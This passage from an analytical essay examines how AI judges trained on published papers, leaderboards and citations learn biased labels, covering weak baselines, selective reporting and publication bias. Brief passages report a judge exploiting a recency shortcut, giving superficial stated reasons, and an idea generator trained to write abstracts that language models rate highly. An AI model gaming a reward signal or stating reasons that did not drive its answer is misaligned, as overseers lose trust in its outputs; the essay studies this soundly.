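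The judge doesn't see authors' names or results, but a description can still reveal which method the paper proposed. A paper explains its own method at length and its baselines in a sentence or two. Its own method also tends to be newer, more elaborate and more closely fitted to the task. Mule and colleagues partly addressed this by tracing methods back to the papers that introduced them, which required downloading another 908 papers. Each method's description is then based on an account by someone who favored it.

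How much the shortcut helps a judge depends on how many pairs in the dataset include the paper's own method. A table comparing that method with four others yields ten pairs, four of which include it. If it wins 90% of those four and the judge guesses consistently on the other six, the judge scores 66%. If 80% of the pairs include the paper's own method, the same rule scores 82%, more than the trained system scored. Nobody seems to have counted how many of the pairs used by Wen and colleagues include the paper's own method, or how often it wins them. The nearest figure is probably the 93% from the review of fluid-flow research, a different field with a known problem of weak baselines.

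For leaderboards, Mule and colleagues provide a partial count by reporting how often the newer idea won. It won in 57.1% of their training pairs and the older idea won in 17.7%. In the remaining 25.2%, both ideas came from the same year. Excluding same-year pairs, the newer idea won 76% of the time. Date is a rough stand-in for which idea was the paper's proposal, since researchers proposing the newer method usually knew the older score and had a reason to publish if they beat it. Methods also improve over the years, so part of the 76% must be real progress, and the count can't separate that progress from the effect of selective publication.

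Someone who always chose the newer idea, and made an arbitrary but fixed choice when the years matched, would expect to score 67% on the same-field test. That is ten points below the trained judge and six points above GPT-5. Of the test's 869 pairs, the newer idea won 482, the older one won 185, and 202 had ideas from the same year.

How much harm the shortcut does depends on what the agent is comparing. If it compares two of its own candidates, both are new proposals, so the shortcut favours neither and the judge has to rely on whatever else it learned. If it compares a new idea with the method it already has, the shortcut favours the new idea every time. The training pairs are therefore most misleading about the comparison a research agent needs to make before it spends any money.

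### Tests for shortcuts

Wen and colleagues tested their system for several shortcuts, including a preference for recent ideas or longer descriptions. They also added the name of a famous laboratory, such as Google DeepMind, to the description of every losing idea. A judge that relied on prestige would then have made many more mistakes, but theirs did not.

Wen and colleagues also automated the search for shortcuts. A language model looked at five pairs at a time, sorted into ideas that the judge preferred and ideas that it rejected, and suggested how the two groups differed. After 500 rounds, they checked each suggestion against the whole test set, asking whether the winning idea had more of the suggested quality than the losing one. They kept the 289 suggestions that held for between 25% and 75% of pairs. A judge that relies on a shortcut should be less accurate on pairs where the suggestion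 doesn't hold, so they flagged the 34 suggestions for which accuracy on those pairs fell below 62% and cleared the other 255.

This is decent evidence that the system doesn't rely on a crude shortcut. Even for the flagged suggestions, it was right on 61.3% of the pairs where the winner lacked the suggested quality. A judge that went by that quality alone would have done far worse. The results from the human experts and o3 also support this indirectly. If the authors' method were easy to spot and nearly always won, the experts and o3 would probably have picked it more often than not, but they scored no better than chance. However, a model can learn cues from 6,000 labelled examples that an expert comparing ideas would never think to use.

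The flagged suggestions are a bit worrying for the same reason. Two of them were that the preferred idea was more complex and that it was more specialised, with detailed mechanisms tailored to the task. One would expect a paper's own method to differ from its baselines in both ways. Accuracy was 80.6% when the winning idea was more specialised and 62.0% when it wasn't. Wen and colleagues reply that it is harder to predict the failure of a complicated or specialised idea, which may well be true. They also tested for a preference for entirely novel ideas over small changes to existing ones and did not flag it, which counts against the shortcut.

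The procedure also discards any quality that nearly all winners share, because it keeps only suggestions that hold for at most 75% of pairs. If the authors' method won more than three quarters of the test pairs, a suggestion that accurately described it would have dropped out before the test. The limit presumably exists because a lopsided split leaves too few pairs on one side to measure. None of the published tests seems to take the more direct approach of labeling which idea in each pair was the paper's own and reporting accuracy on the pairs where that idea lost.

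Mule and colleagues come closest, because they report accuracy separately by date. Their label-only judge was right on 84.9% of pairs when the newer idea had won and on 69.7% when the older one had. A judge that simply picked the newer idea would score near zero on the pairs the older idea had won, so this one must have learned something else as well. But the 15-point gap is hard to attribute to chance and suggests that an idea's apparent age influences the judge's answer.

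Mule and colleagues draw attention to the easiest pairs, those about three standard deviations apart, where most of their trained judges showed a strong recency bias. On these pairs, the label-only judge was 89.0% accurate when the newer idea won and 58.3% accurate when the older idea won. But the older idea won only 12 of them, and the judge got 7 of those right. The hardest pairs are better evidence because the older idea won 106 of them, and the gap between the two accuracies was 17 points. Mule and colleagues attribute the bias to the imbalance in the data and argue that recent ideas often are stronger. That may justify the bias on a leaderboard, but the bias doesn't help in choosing among an agent's ideas, which are all equally new.

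For that purpose, the best guide is probably the 202 pairs from the same year, on which the label-only judge scored 65.4% and the judge trained to give reasons scored 58.4%. The judge trained to give reasons did best of the variants on the pairs from Wen and colleagues, but its reasons had often shrunk to superficial remarks, such as that one idea was "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates. A model's stated reason may not be what produced its answer, but training rewarded this model only for right answers in the right format, and "more recent" was among the justifications it ended up giving.

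### The 33 unpublished pairs

Testing a judge on unfiltered ideas requires running experiments and keeping every result. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) did this in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* for ideas about prompting language models, some from human experts and some from an AI system. They randomly assigned the ideas to researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours on each and wrote a short paper whatever the result. Of the 66 researchers who started, 43 finished. One dropped out because the idea was too vague and the others for personal reasons, so it seems that nobody dropped out because of disappointing results.

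Wen and colleagues obtained 35 ideas from this line of work that had not been released online and paired them with their baselines. After ties were removed, 33 pairs remained, and the system was right on 21 of them (63.6%, with a 95% interval from about 47% to 78%). Random guessing would get 21 or more right about 8% of the time. The system did almost equally well on 45 published pairs from the same field, language processing, where it scored 64.4%. But both tests had so few pairs that they could easily have missed a 15-point drop from published to unpublished ideas.

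The bigger difficulty is that every pair sets a new idea against a baseline, so the shortcut applies to all of them. If 21 of the 33 new ideas beat their baselines, always picking the new idea would match the system's score of 63.6%. If only 12 did, always picking the baseline would match it. If the pairs split about evenly, neither rule would score much above 50%, and the system's score would be more impressive. Interpreting the result therefore requires knowing how often the new ideas won, which does not seem to have been published.

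In the study by Si and colleagues, reviewers scored the effectiveness of each finished project from 1 to 10, where 3 means mostly on par with existing baselines, 5 means mixed results with very small gains, and 6 means noticeable improvements on some datasets. The human ideas averaged 4.8 and the AI system's ideas 4.1. One reviewer wrote that an AI idea called "Empathetic Cascading Networks" showed no marked improvement over basic empathy prompting. A typical new idea therefore performed somewhere between on par with baselines and mixed, far from the consistent wins in published tables.

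Averages can't be turned into a count of wins, because a method with tiny gains on two of three benchmarks wins the vote but still gets a 4 or 5 from a reviewer. My best guess is that the wins are split fairly evenly or somewhat favour the baselines.

In that case, a judge that used only the shortcut would have scored about 50% or less, so the score of 63.6% is weak evidence that the system uses something beyond the shortcut.

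### Judges tested on executed runs

Research agents can run far more experiments than paid volunteers, and their logs include the failures. Zheng and colleagues used such logs to build 18,438 comparisons between two machine-learning programs, and asked models that had not been trained for the task to choose the better one. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking was right on 61.5% and GPT-5.1 on 58.8%. Always picking the more complex program scored 50.8%, barely better than chance, although complexity was one of the qualities that raised concerns for the judge trained on papers. Competition programs are not research ideas, so the contrast is only suggestive, but the scores of similarly simple rules would be worth reporting for every judge trained on papers.

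Ko and colleagues' model, which predicts what a program will print, beat three such rules. One gives the most common outcome for the task, one copies the result of the most similar program in the training data, and one copies the result of the program that the new one modifies. The model predicted all the syntax errors, which are visible in the code, and did worst on programs that ran out of time.

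Researchers can also test a judge by measuring how much it improves an agent's results. In *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026), an agent wrote 15 candidate programs at each step, and a language model not trained for this task chose which one to run by comparing them in pairs in a knockout tournament. The model also saw earlier programs from the same search with their scores. With this judge, the agent's average score on 20 tasks after 24 hours rose from 0.684 to 0.711, where 1 matches the best published result. Running every candidate and keeping the best gave 0.748, not counting the extra computing time, so the judge achieved about 40% of the gain from running them all. A version that ran small pilot experiments before choosing reached 0.729, or about 70% of that gain.

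Logs are also selective. For a separate test of accuracy, Foster and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of programs from earlier searches and labelled the one that led to the better final result as the winner. They acknowledge that the search biases this label, because the agent spent more effort on programs that scored well early, which gave them more chances to improve. A program that the agent abandoned after a slow start counts as a failure, much like an idea that researchers dropped after poor early results.

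The newest test avoids this by running every idea. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026), three language models proposed 288 changes to working solutions on eight competition tasks. Five models then predicted the new score, without any training on past outcomes. Claude Opus 5.5 got the direction of the change right for 82% of the ideas, and the weakest model, Kimi K3, for 69%. About 43% of the ideas improved the score, so always predicting the same direction would have been right at most about 57% of the time. The 2025 finding that models without such training do no better than guessing doesn't hold for current models on this kind of task.

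The test is easier than an agent's real problem in one respect. Bansal and colleagues asked for half of the ideas to make the score worse while looking plausible, so some of the 82% may come from telling intended failures from intended improvements. But the intention did not always match the result. One proposal that was meant to do harm strengthened the regularisation of a dog-breed classifier tenfold and improved the score by one standard deviation. Opus 5.5 had predicted a drop of more than one standard deviation. The models also saw the complete code and the exact edit. The three strongest did worse when given only the idea, which is closer to what a judge trained on papers has to work with.

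An agent also can't tell from accuracy alone which predictions to trust. *SciPredict* (2026), a test on experiments in the natural sciences, found that models were right about 20% of the time regardless of their confidence. Human experts' accuracy rose from about 5% to about 80% as they judged outcomes more predictable. An agent that could likewise tell which outcomes it predicts reliably could skip those experiments and run the rest.

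The same 288 ideas give a first look at how often new ideas improve on the starting solution when nobody filters the results. Among ideas meant to improve the score, 88% of those from Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded, compared with 62% from GPT-6 Astra and 52% from Kimi K3. These rates are well above the 30% in the invented example, partly because Bansal and colleagues chose starting solutions from the middle of the leaderboard, which left room for improvement. A judge that always favoured the new idea would look excellent on Fable 5.1's ideas but do little better than chance on Kimi K3's. As an agent's solution improves and gains get harder to find, the success rate should fall for every proposer, and such a judge will make more mistakes.

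## Benchmark choice and weak baselines in the training labels

A training label can be wrong even when the study was published and every number in it is accurate. Authors decide which benchmarks to use, which older methods to compare against, how carefully to tune each method and which runs to report. So a judge trained on the label "works" learns only that the idea beat a particular baseline on particular benchmarks, in a comparison that the idea's own authors set up. Where other researchers have repeated such comparisons with stronger or better-tuned baselines, many of the published gains nearly disappeared and some became losses.

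### Three wins out of ten

Suppose a new method is exactly as good as its rival, and researchers compare the two on ten benchmarks. If the new method has an independent 50% chance of winning each benchmark, it has a 94.5% chance of winning at least three (968 of the 1,024 equally likely patterns of wins and losses). The researchers can therefore nearly always report three wins using only real scores. Even a worse method, with a 30% chance of winning each benchmark, wins at least three 62% of the time.

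The vote over benchmarks that Wen, Si and colleagues used to label idea pairs averages out luck on single benchmarks if nobody chose them by their results, but it can't make up for the ones that authors left out. If the authors in the example report only their best results, the vote goes as follows:

| Benchmarks reported, out of ten | Chance that the vote favours the new method |
|---|---|
| 3 | 98.9% |
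| 5 | 94.5% |
| 7 | 82.8% |
| 9 | 62.3% |
| 10 | 37.7% (and 24.6% ties) |

Authors can produce a table with three wins and two losses just as often as one with three wins and no losses, even though the mixed table looks candid. Real benchmarks overlap, which weakens the effect of choosing which ones to report. If all ten always agreed, authors would gain nothing by leaving some out, and the vote would favour the new method half the time.

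Uneven effort has a similar effect. Suppose authors run their method with five different settings and report the best score, but run an equally good baseline only once. Each of the six runs is equally likely to score highest, so the new method wins 5/6 of the time, or 83%. Voting across benchmarks makes this bias worse. If the same thing happens independently on every benchmark, the new method wins a majority vote over three benchmarks 93% of the time, and over nine benchmarks 99% of the time. Requiring more benchmarks limits how selectively authors can choose them, but it also makes a win over an under-tuned baseline look more conclusive.

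### Weak baselines in fluid dynamics

*Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, the review of fluid-flow research, contains the most careful count of weak baselines. Standard numerical methods solve the equations of fluid flow accurately but often slowly, so many researchers have trained neural networks to approximate the solutions faster. McGreivy and Hakim set two rules for a fair comparison. The first is to compare the methods at equal accuracy or equal running time, because a numerical method can also run many times faster if it uses a coarser grid and gives up some accuracy. The second is to use a baseline that is efficient for the problem.

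They searched the publications of 258 authors and every article that cited either of two key papers. Of the 358 candidates they found, 82 compared a neural network's speed, or some proxy for it, with that of a standard numerical method. They left out physics-informed neural networks, a popular technique known to be slower than standard methods at this task. Of the 82 articles, 76 (93%) claimed that the network beat the standard method, four reported that it lost, and two had similar or mixed results. Of the 76 claims, 60 (79%) broke at least one of the rules, 14 passed and two were doubtful. The most common fault was comparing a rough answer from the network with a precise one from the standard method, and it was the only definite violation in 35 of the 60. Articles with fair comparisons tended to claim smaller gains.

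McGreivy and Hakim also repeated the comparisons from ten of the articles against stronger baselines, and the baseline beat the neural network in seven. One widely cited network had been presented as up to 1,000 times faster than standard solvers, but was seven times faster than the stronger baseline. Another network with a claimed thousandfold speedup was ten times slower. A judge's label for whether the network was the best available method would have changed in seven of the ten cases. The ten were mostly well-known papers on fairly simple problems, so the proportion may be different for the rest.

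The verdicts on the other articles depend on two researchers' knowledge of numerical methods. The researchers passed an article whenever they were unsure, and they emailed every article's authors to ask about mistakes. They received 15 replies, covering 23 articles. Authors disagreed with the verdicts in six replies, and the researchers changed six of their 76 entries in response to the correspondence. The 79% therefore seems fairly reliable for this field, but it is not an estimate for machine learning as a whole.

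McGreivy and Hakim used the techniques they had left out to test for selective reporting. Of the 76 articles that claimed to beat standard methods, 80% mentioned relative speed or compute use in the abstract. Among 60 articles on physics-informed networks, whose authors must have known that their method was slower, only 8% mentioned it in the abstract and 12% anywhere in the article. These articles still reported accuracy, but most left out the unfavorable comparison, so a dataset built from those papers has no label showing that the method was slower.

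### Re-tests with equal tuning

In most of machine learning, the baseline is another machine-learning method, and its usual weakness is poor tuning. Tuning means searching for good values of settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. Researchers have a strong reason to tune their own method and much less reason to use computing time tuning somebody else's.

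An early example comes from metric learning, which trains networks to place similar images close together for tasks such as image search. Papers in the field often claimed to have more than doubled the accuracy of the contrastive loss, a training objective from 2006. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, gave 14 methods the same network and 50 rounds of automatic tuning each. The contrastive loss was the most accurate on a standard set of bird photographs, at 68.1%, and trailed the best method by three or four points on two other datasets. Some of the low scores in the literature seemed to come from a 2016 paper that had implemented the old methods badly, and later papers had kept citing its numbers.

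Recommender systems have had the same problem for longer. *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach, 2019) could reproduce only seven of 18 neural recommenders, and simple tuned methods could often beat six of those. *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models* (Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach, 2025) got five recent neural models to run, and each performed worse than at least one traditional method. One of the original papers had fixed an important setting, the embedding size, at 64 for every model "for a fair comparison". Shehzad and colleagues point out that it needs tuning for each model, so holding it equal can be unfair.

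The newest re-tests concern language models. LoRA adapts a large model with little compute by training a small number of added weights. Dozens of papers propose variants meant to improve it, and one reported a gain of 37.2% on commonsense reasoning. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, tuned plain LoRA and nine variants separately and found that their best scores were all within 1–2% of each other. The best learning rate differed as much as tenfold between methods, so a comparison at one fixed rate favours whichever method that rate suits. Of the 64 earlier papers they checked, 46 had used a fixed rate. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), which ran more than 3,000 experiments, also found that plain LoRA could match or beat most variants when properly configured. If the true differences are this small, the correct label for many of these pairs is close to a tie.

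A weak baseline can exaggerate a method's gain without making the label wrong, though. Optimizers are the rules that update a network's weights during training, and several new ones were supposed to train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard choice. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found that tuning only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe could make it up to twice as fast. Against a well-tuned AdamW, no rival was more than 1.4 times as fast, and the advantage fell to about 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion parameters. The best new optimizers still beat AdamW, so a judge trained only on which method won would have learned the right answer about them, but one trained on the reported speedups would have learned to greatly overestimate the gains.

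Re-tests have weaknesses too. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang and colleagues, 2021) found that many proposed changes to the Transformer, the standard design for language models, brought no improvement in a shared setting. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) tested 20 newer changes. Only two stood out at 1.2 billion parameters after a correction for multiple comparisons, and one of those failed to train stably at 3 billion. However, the newer study used the same training recipe for every change. Wen, Hall and colleagues found that even similar optimizers can need very different settings, so some of the changes might have done better with their own recipe.

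Researchers also tend to re-test fields they already suspect, and a re-test that confirms the original claims makes a less interesting paper. Not every baseline is as weak as the ones in these studies. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) examined 20 baselines from scientific applications of machine learning and found that their original authors had already tuned ten of them. An AI agent that could only adjust settings achieved just a small fraction of the improvement it made when it could also change the method, so tuning alone does not explain the gains.

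### Private testing on a leaderboard

Readers of a paper usually can't tell how many versions its authors tried, but in one case outsiders were able to count them. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that rates language models by having people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies tested many private versions there and published a score only for the one they chose. The researchers counted ten private versions from Google and 27 from Meta between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta released Llama 4. The paper discloses that several of the researchers work for Cohere, which also has models on the leaderboard.

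To see how much repeated testing can raise a score, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company that publishes only its best score benefits from this noise. If the intervals, which extend about 21 points either way, are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and the luckiest of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high on average.

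The two sides disagree most about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena objects that such figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions vary. LMArena estimates a gain of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks towards zero as new votes come in. It also says that its policy, public since March 2024, lets any company test as many versions as capacity allows. It promised that if a company has tested more than ten versions in parallel, it will mark the score as "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes arrive.

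LMArena's argument about fresh votes is sound for a live leaderboard, but it gives little reassurance about training labels, because a results table in a paper never receives fresh votes. If a paper reports the luckiest of 27 versions, that score stays in the table, and anyone who builds idea pairs from the table will copy the error.

### Errors that average out and errors that lean one way

The difference between two published scores has several parts:

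reported gap = true gap + (boost to the new method − boost to the old method) + noise.

The boosts include anything that raises a method's score without improving the method, such as extra tuning or favourable benchmarks. Noise is harmless in the long run if it is equally likely to help either side. If it flips 20% of labels at random, a kind of idea that truly wins 70% of the time appears to win 62%, and one that truly wins 40% appears to win 44%. The gap narrows, but a judge with enough examples can still learn which kind wins more often.

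Inflated scores barely affect a comparison when every method benefits equally. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models to study the effect of choosing a model's settings by its score on the final test data, which textbooks forbid. This inflated scores on all five benchmarks but barely changed the ranking when every model was tuned the same way. Comparing a model tuned this way with one tuned properly was unfair. A bad practice applied to every method may therefore distort a judge's labels less than good practice applied only to the authors' own method.

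Under-tuning older methods is the clearest case of a one-sided error. It nearly always favours the newer idea, so more papers make a judge more confident that the newer idea is better. The error is also not small compared with noise. In reinforcement learning, where models learn by trial and error, *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) found that scores varied more between settings than between random seeds in 92% of cases. Copied scores add to the problem. If ten metric-learning papers cite the same bad score for the contrastive loss, a judge is trained on ten unfavourable results that all come from one faulty implementation.

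The size of the error probably varies between fields, and if so, it can also reverse rankings. Suppose that in one field, where baselines are hard to tune, new ideas truly beat a well-tuned baseline 20% of the time, and weak baselines turn 60% of the failures into wins. The published success rate is then 68%. In another field, new ideas truly win 50% of the time, and only 10% of failures become wins, so the published rate is 55%. A judge trained on both would prefer ideas from the first field. These numbers are invented, but the LoRA and optimizer re-tests suggest that some published wins are much more reliable than others.

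Some labels should be less affected. When a paper compares two older methods, its authors have no obvious reason to favour either, although they may have tuned both badly. On a leaderboard, each method's score may come from a paper whose authors wanted that method to do well.

### Benchmarks chosen for a purpose

Researchers can fairly reply that choosing benchmarks is part of their job. A method for summarising long documents should be tested on long documents, and its failure on short ones may not matter. Counting every benchmark equally could then produce the opposite error, marking down a specialised method that is the best choice for its purpose. A simple baseline can also be appropriate. McGreivy and Hakim accepted one paper's comparison of a network with a simple solver instead of the usual efficient one. The network was meant for real-time computer graphics, where speed matters more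 than accuracy, and its authors' argument that the usual solver would be less efficient there seemed plausible.

The optimizer re-test also shows that which method is better may depend on the test conditions. Wen, Hall and colleagues found that the Muon optimizer did best when there was relatively little training data for the size of the model, but two others overtook it when there was much more. A separate study at the same time ranked the optimizers differently, apparently in large part because it processed less data at each training step. Authors who tested Muon only in the conditions that suit it would be reporting a true and useful result, provided they stated those conditions.

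This defence works only when authors choose the purpose, and benchmarks to match it, before they see where the method wins. McGreivy and Hakim similarly call researchers' freedom valuable until they start making decisions about analysis and reporting after seeing the results. A finished paper rarely shows whether the purpose or the results came first. Judges see a research goal next to each pair of ideas, so in principle they could learn that a method works for one purpose and not for another. But in the dataset of Wen, Si and colleagues, the goal comes from the finished paper, which the authors wrote after seeing where their method had won.

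## Judges trained on citations, reviews and later publications

Citations and review scores come from people other than a paper's authors, so comparing against a weak baseline isn't enough to guarantee a paper a good label. But these labels record approval, which depends only partly on whether an idea works, and nearly all of them cover work that somebody chose to write up. Most of the evidence on what wins approval comes from psychology and economics. In those fields, citation counts are of little or no use in predicting whether a finding will replicate, and researchers think less of a study when its result is null.

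### A judge trained on citations

Tong and colleagues built citation pairs in which the winner had at least eight more citations than the loser, and the loser had at most 70% as many as the winner. Physics made up 83% of the pairs and computer science about 10%. They trained the judge with reinforcement learning. It wrote out its reasoning, picked a winner and received a reward if its pick had more citations.

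On 1,000 test pairs with wider citation gaps, the judge with 30 billion parameters reached a swap-consistent accuracy of 82.7%, up from 69.7% before training. The best untrained model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, scored 81.6%. The 11-pair difference could easily be chance, and on computer science GPT-5.4 was ahead by 87.5% to 83.5%. GPT-5.4 may have recognised some famous papers, but general-purpose models still seem to learn a good deal about what gets cited without special training. The trained judge did equally well (83.1%) on papers from 2025, which were not in its training pairs.

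Training on citations also made the judge better at predicting other kinds of approval. Its accuracy at picking the paper with higher review scores at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, rose from 76.8% to 88.5%, though each pair contained one paper from the top tenth of submissions and one from the bottom tenth. On a measure of online attention, its accuracy rose from 78.1% to 86.3%. Citations, reviews and online attention therefore seem to depend on overlapping qualities, but none of these tests measured whether the ideas worked.

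Ai2's *PreScience* (2026), a benchmark on forecasting research, found that highly cited papers were the hardest to predict, so predictions may be least accurate where they would be most useful. *TastyBench*, which asks models to predict how fast papers collect citations, suggests that citations may themselves be a flawed measure of research taste.

### The case for approval labels

Citations at least partly reflect whether a gain mattered, which a results table doesn't show, since an idea can beat its baseline and still be useless. Matching the papers in each pair by field and date stops a judge from scoring well just by preferring crowded fields or older papers that have had longer to collect citations.

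The effect of fame is harder to remove, but Tong and colleagues made a reasonable attempt. They built 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer science professor and came from the same quarter and subject category. In another 245 pairs, the two papers were on very similar topics. Training still improved accuracy on both sets, by 8 to 12 percentage points.

Citation pairs also avoid the proposed-method shortcut described earlier. Each abstract presents its own authors' idea, so favoring whatever the authors proposed doesn't help the judge choose between them. Where researchers reuse each other's code, a method that fails for everyone who tries it should eventually be cited less, although nobody seems to have measured how strong this effect is.

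### The missing chance of success

Tong and colleagues define a paper's impact as the total number of citations it can be expected to collect. They then apply the same measure to new ideas, as if each were already a published paper. For an idea that nobody has tried, the expected number of citations is

P(published) × average citations if published,

and published papers provide evidence only about the second factor. Suppose an agent can try one of three ideas, and that only ideas that work get published:

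| | Chance of working | Citations if it works | Expected citations per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea A | 60% | 20 | 12 |
| Idea B | 20% | 100 | 20 |
| Idea C | 2% | 200 | 4 |

In this invented example, B is the best choice and C the worst. A judge trained on citations would rank C first, because the few published papers like it have the most citations and the failures were never published. This problem would remain even if citations measured importance perfectly. A judge that predicted only the chance of success would also choose badly and pick A. An agent could multiply one judge's estimate of the chance of success by another's estimate of the payoff, but the first estimate would have to be calibrated, which is difficult when failures are missing from the training data.

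### Training an idea generator on the judge's verdicts

Tong and colleagues used a smaller judge, with 4 billion parameters, to supply the rewards for training two idea generators. Each generator read the title and abstract of a highly cited 2025 paper and wrote a title and abstract for a follow-up. After the larger generator had trained on 4,000 papers, three other language models compared its follow-ups with those from its untrained version. By majority vote, they chose the trained version's follow-up for 81.5% of 200 test papers. Nobody carried out any of the ideas.

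Most of this improvement may have little to do with citations. In a comparison run, Tong and colleagues rewarded the generator using their judge's base model, a 4-billion-parameter model that had not been trained on citation pairs. The resulting generator beat its untrained version 73.0% of the time. An unchanged generator would score 50%, so the base model's rewards produced nearly three quarters of the gain. On test papers from later in 2025, they produced about 62% of it. Much of the training may have just taught the generator to write the kind of abstract that language models rate highly.

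Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation may not reflect the ideas' real impact, and suggest implementing some of the ideas in future work. They also note that some papers earn their citations late, that their field categories are coarse, and that their controls can't remove every bias. Their notion of taste leaves out other skills, such as assessing whether an experiment is feasible.

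They also mention that the judge learns mainly from titles and abstracts, which seems an especially serious limit. The abstract of a finished paper usually reports the findings, so the judge may be responding to the result as well as the idea. A generator can easily add a confident claim to its abstract, so over-optimisation is a concern if training continues for long.

### Citations and failed replications

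*Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) compared citations to 80 papers from psychology, economics and the journals *Nature* and *Science* that three large projects had tried to replicate. By the end of 2019, the papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that replicated, or about 16 more per year. The gap did not change significantly after the failures became public. In a sample of later citations to the papers that failed, only 12% acknowledged the failure.

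Experts bet on the outcomes before the replications began. The papers they thought less likely to replicate had more citations, so the citation counts didn't reflect their doubts. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers may apply lower standards when a result is interesting, but say their data provide no evidence on causes.

In a blog post, Gelman and Ting (2024) complain that the press release for Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's paper misreported 153 more citations as "153 times more". They also object to sorting papers into replicable and nonreplicable by whether one replication passed a significance threshold. That objection has some force, because when Serra-Garcia and Gneezy used the size of the replicated effect instead, the relation between replication and citations was in the same direction but only marginally significant. A reader of the post offered a simpler explanation than lax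 reviewing, which is that surprising results attract attention and are also more likely to be flukes.

A larger sample gives little support to the negative link between citations and replicability. *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators of research quality* (Dougherty and Horne, 2022) analysed 190 replication attempts, of which 80 succeeded. Citation counts did not predict success, and the data favoured no relationship over some relationship by about 13 to 1. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* also reports that citations do not predict replicability. So unreliable findings may not get extra citations, but none of these analyses found that citations are a useful sign of reliability.

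Researchers also disagree about whether papers that fail to replicate lose citations. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, studied 228 such papers and estimated that their citations fell by an average of 14% after the failure was published. A fall of that size would not reverse any label under the rules of Tong and colleagues, because the winner would keep 86% of its citations and the loser has at most 70% as many as the winner started with.

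In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), about half of 164 papers replicated. If citations are unrelated to replication, even a judge that predicted citations perfectly would not help identify which findings in these fields are real. Physics and machine learning may be different, especially where other researchers test a method by using it.

### How researchers rate null results

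Peer reviewers see a study's result before they score it. *The Null Result Penalty* (Chopra, Haaland and colleagues, 2022) tested how much the result matters by showing 480 academic economists short descriptions of hypothetical studies. One described a trial that gave $8,000 to students from low-income families. Some economists read that the money raised the share completing a degree by 6.6 percentage points, and others read that the increase was 1.1 points. Both versions had the same sample size and a standard error of 2.9 points, so the two estimates were equally precise, but the second was a null result.

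The economists thought null results were 14.1 percentage points less likely to be published. They also rated those studies 0.37 standard deviations lower in quality and 0.33 lower in importance. The penalty was about as large among journal editors as among PhD students. Telling the economists that experts had predicted a null result didn't reduce the penalty. In a second experiment, PhD students and early-career researchers rated the null results as much less precise, although they could see that the standard errors were identical.

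Only 3.4% of the economists whom Chopra and colleagues invited took part, and they judged invented studies. The economists' answers imply that a significant result is about 1.3 times as likely to be published as a null result, far below the ratio of about three among the TESS survey experiments. The lower ratio fits the earlier evidence that authors do most of the filtering before submission, because Chopra and colleagues asked only about finished studies.

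A research proposal has no results yet, but reviews of finished work give scores that depend partly on the results. Training an AI judge on these scores is partly useful, because they carry indirect information about which ideas worked. But the judge may also learn to score questions with a nearly guaranteed positive answer higher than questions worth asking whatever the answer is.

Developers can try to counter publication bias with instructions. *TIGER* (2026), a paper on generating ideas suited to a researcher's taste, includes a scoring guide for the judging model, which states that a negative-result study can be an important contribution. But instructions may not be enough if the model has learned from thousands of examples to prefer positive results.

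### Scoring ideas against later papers

The publication filter can also affect the tests developers use to evaluate models' ideas. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave research agents the literature up to the end of 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with papers from 2026. A language model checked whether a proposal and a paper shared the same type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan, with rarer matches counting for more. The agents reached about 18% of the human level on ideas and 26% on the literature they cited. The human level is itself low, because the 2026 papers matched only 11% to 14% of one another's ideas on this scale.

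If researchers tried an idea in 2026, saw it fail and published nothing, a proposal for that idea has no published paper to match. The same is true of a good idea that nobody has tried. A proposal that resembles a published paper gets credit even if the paper's gains came from a weak baseline. Other benchmarks also use published papers as the answer key. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) describes one with 3,495 target papers.

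Zhong and colleagues recognised that an unmatched proposal might still be good, so they asked eleven reviewers to rate 96 proposals and 96 papers without knowing which were which. On a scale from 0 to 100, the papers averaged 71 for expected success, matched proposals 54 and unmatched proposals 47. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals are weaker directions rather than overlooked opportunities.

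That may be right on average, but expected success is still a forecast. The reviewers also labelled 86% of the proposals as AI-generated, compared with 39% of the papers, so they may have rated some proposals lower because they seemed machine-written. The results for individual models don't fit the conclusion very well either. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas but got the lowest ratings, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash had some of the lowest match scores but got the highest ratings.

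### Preferences collected before any result

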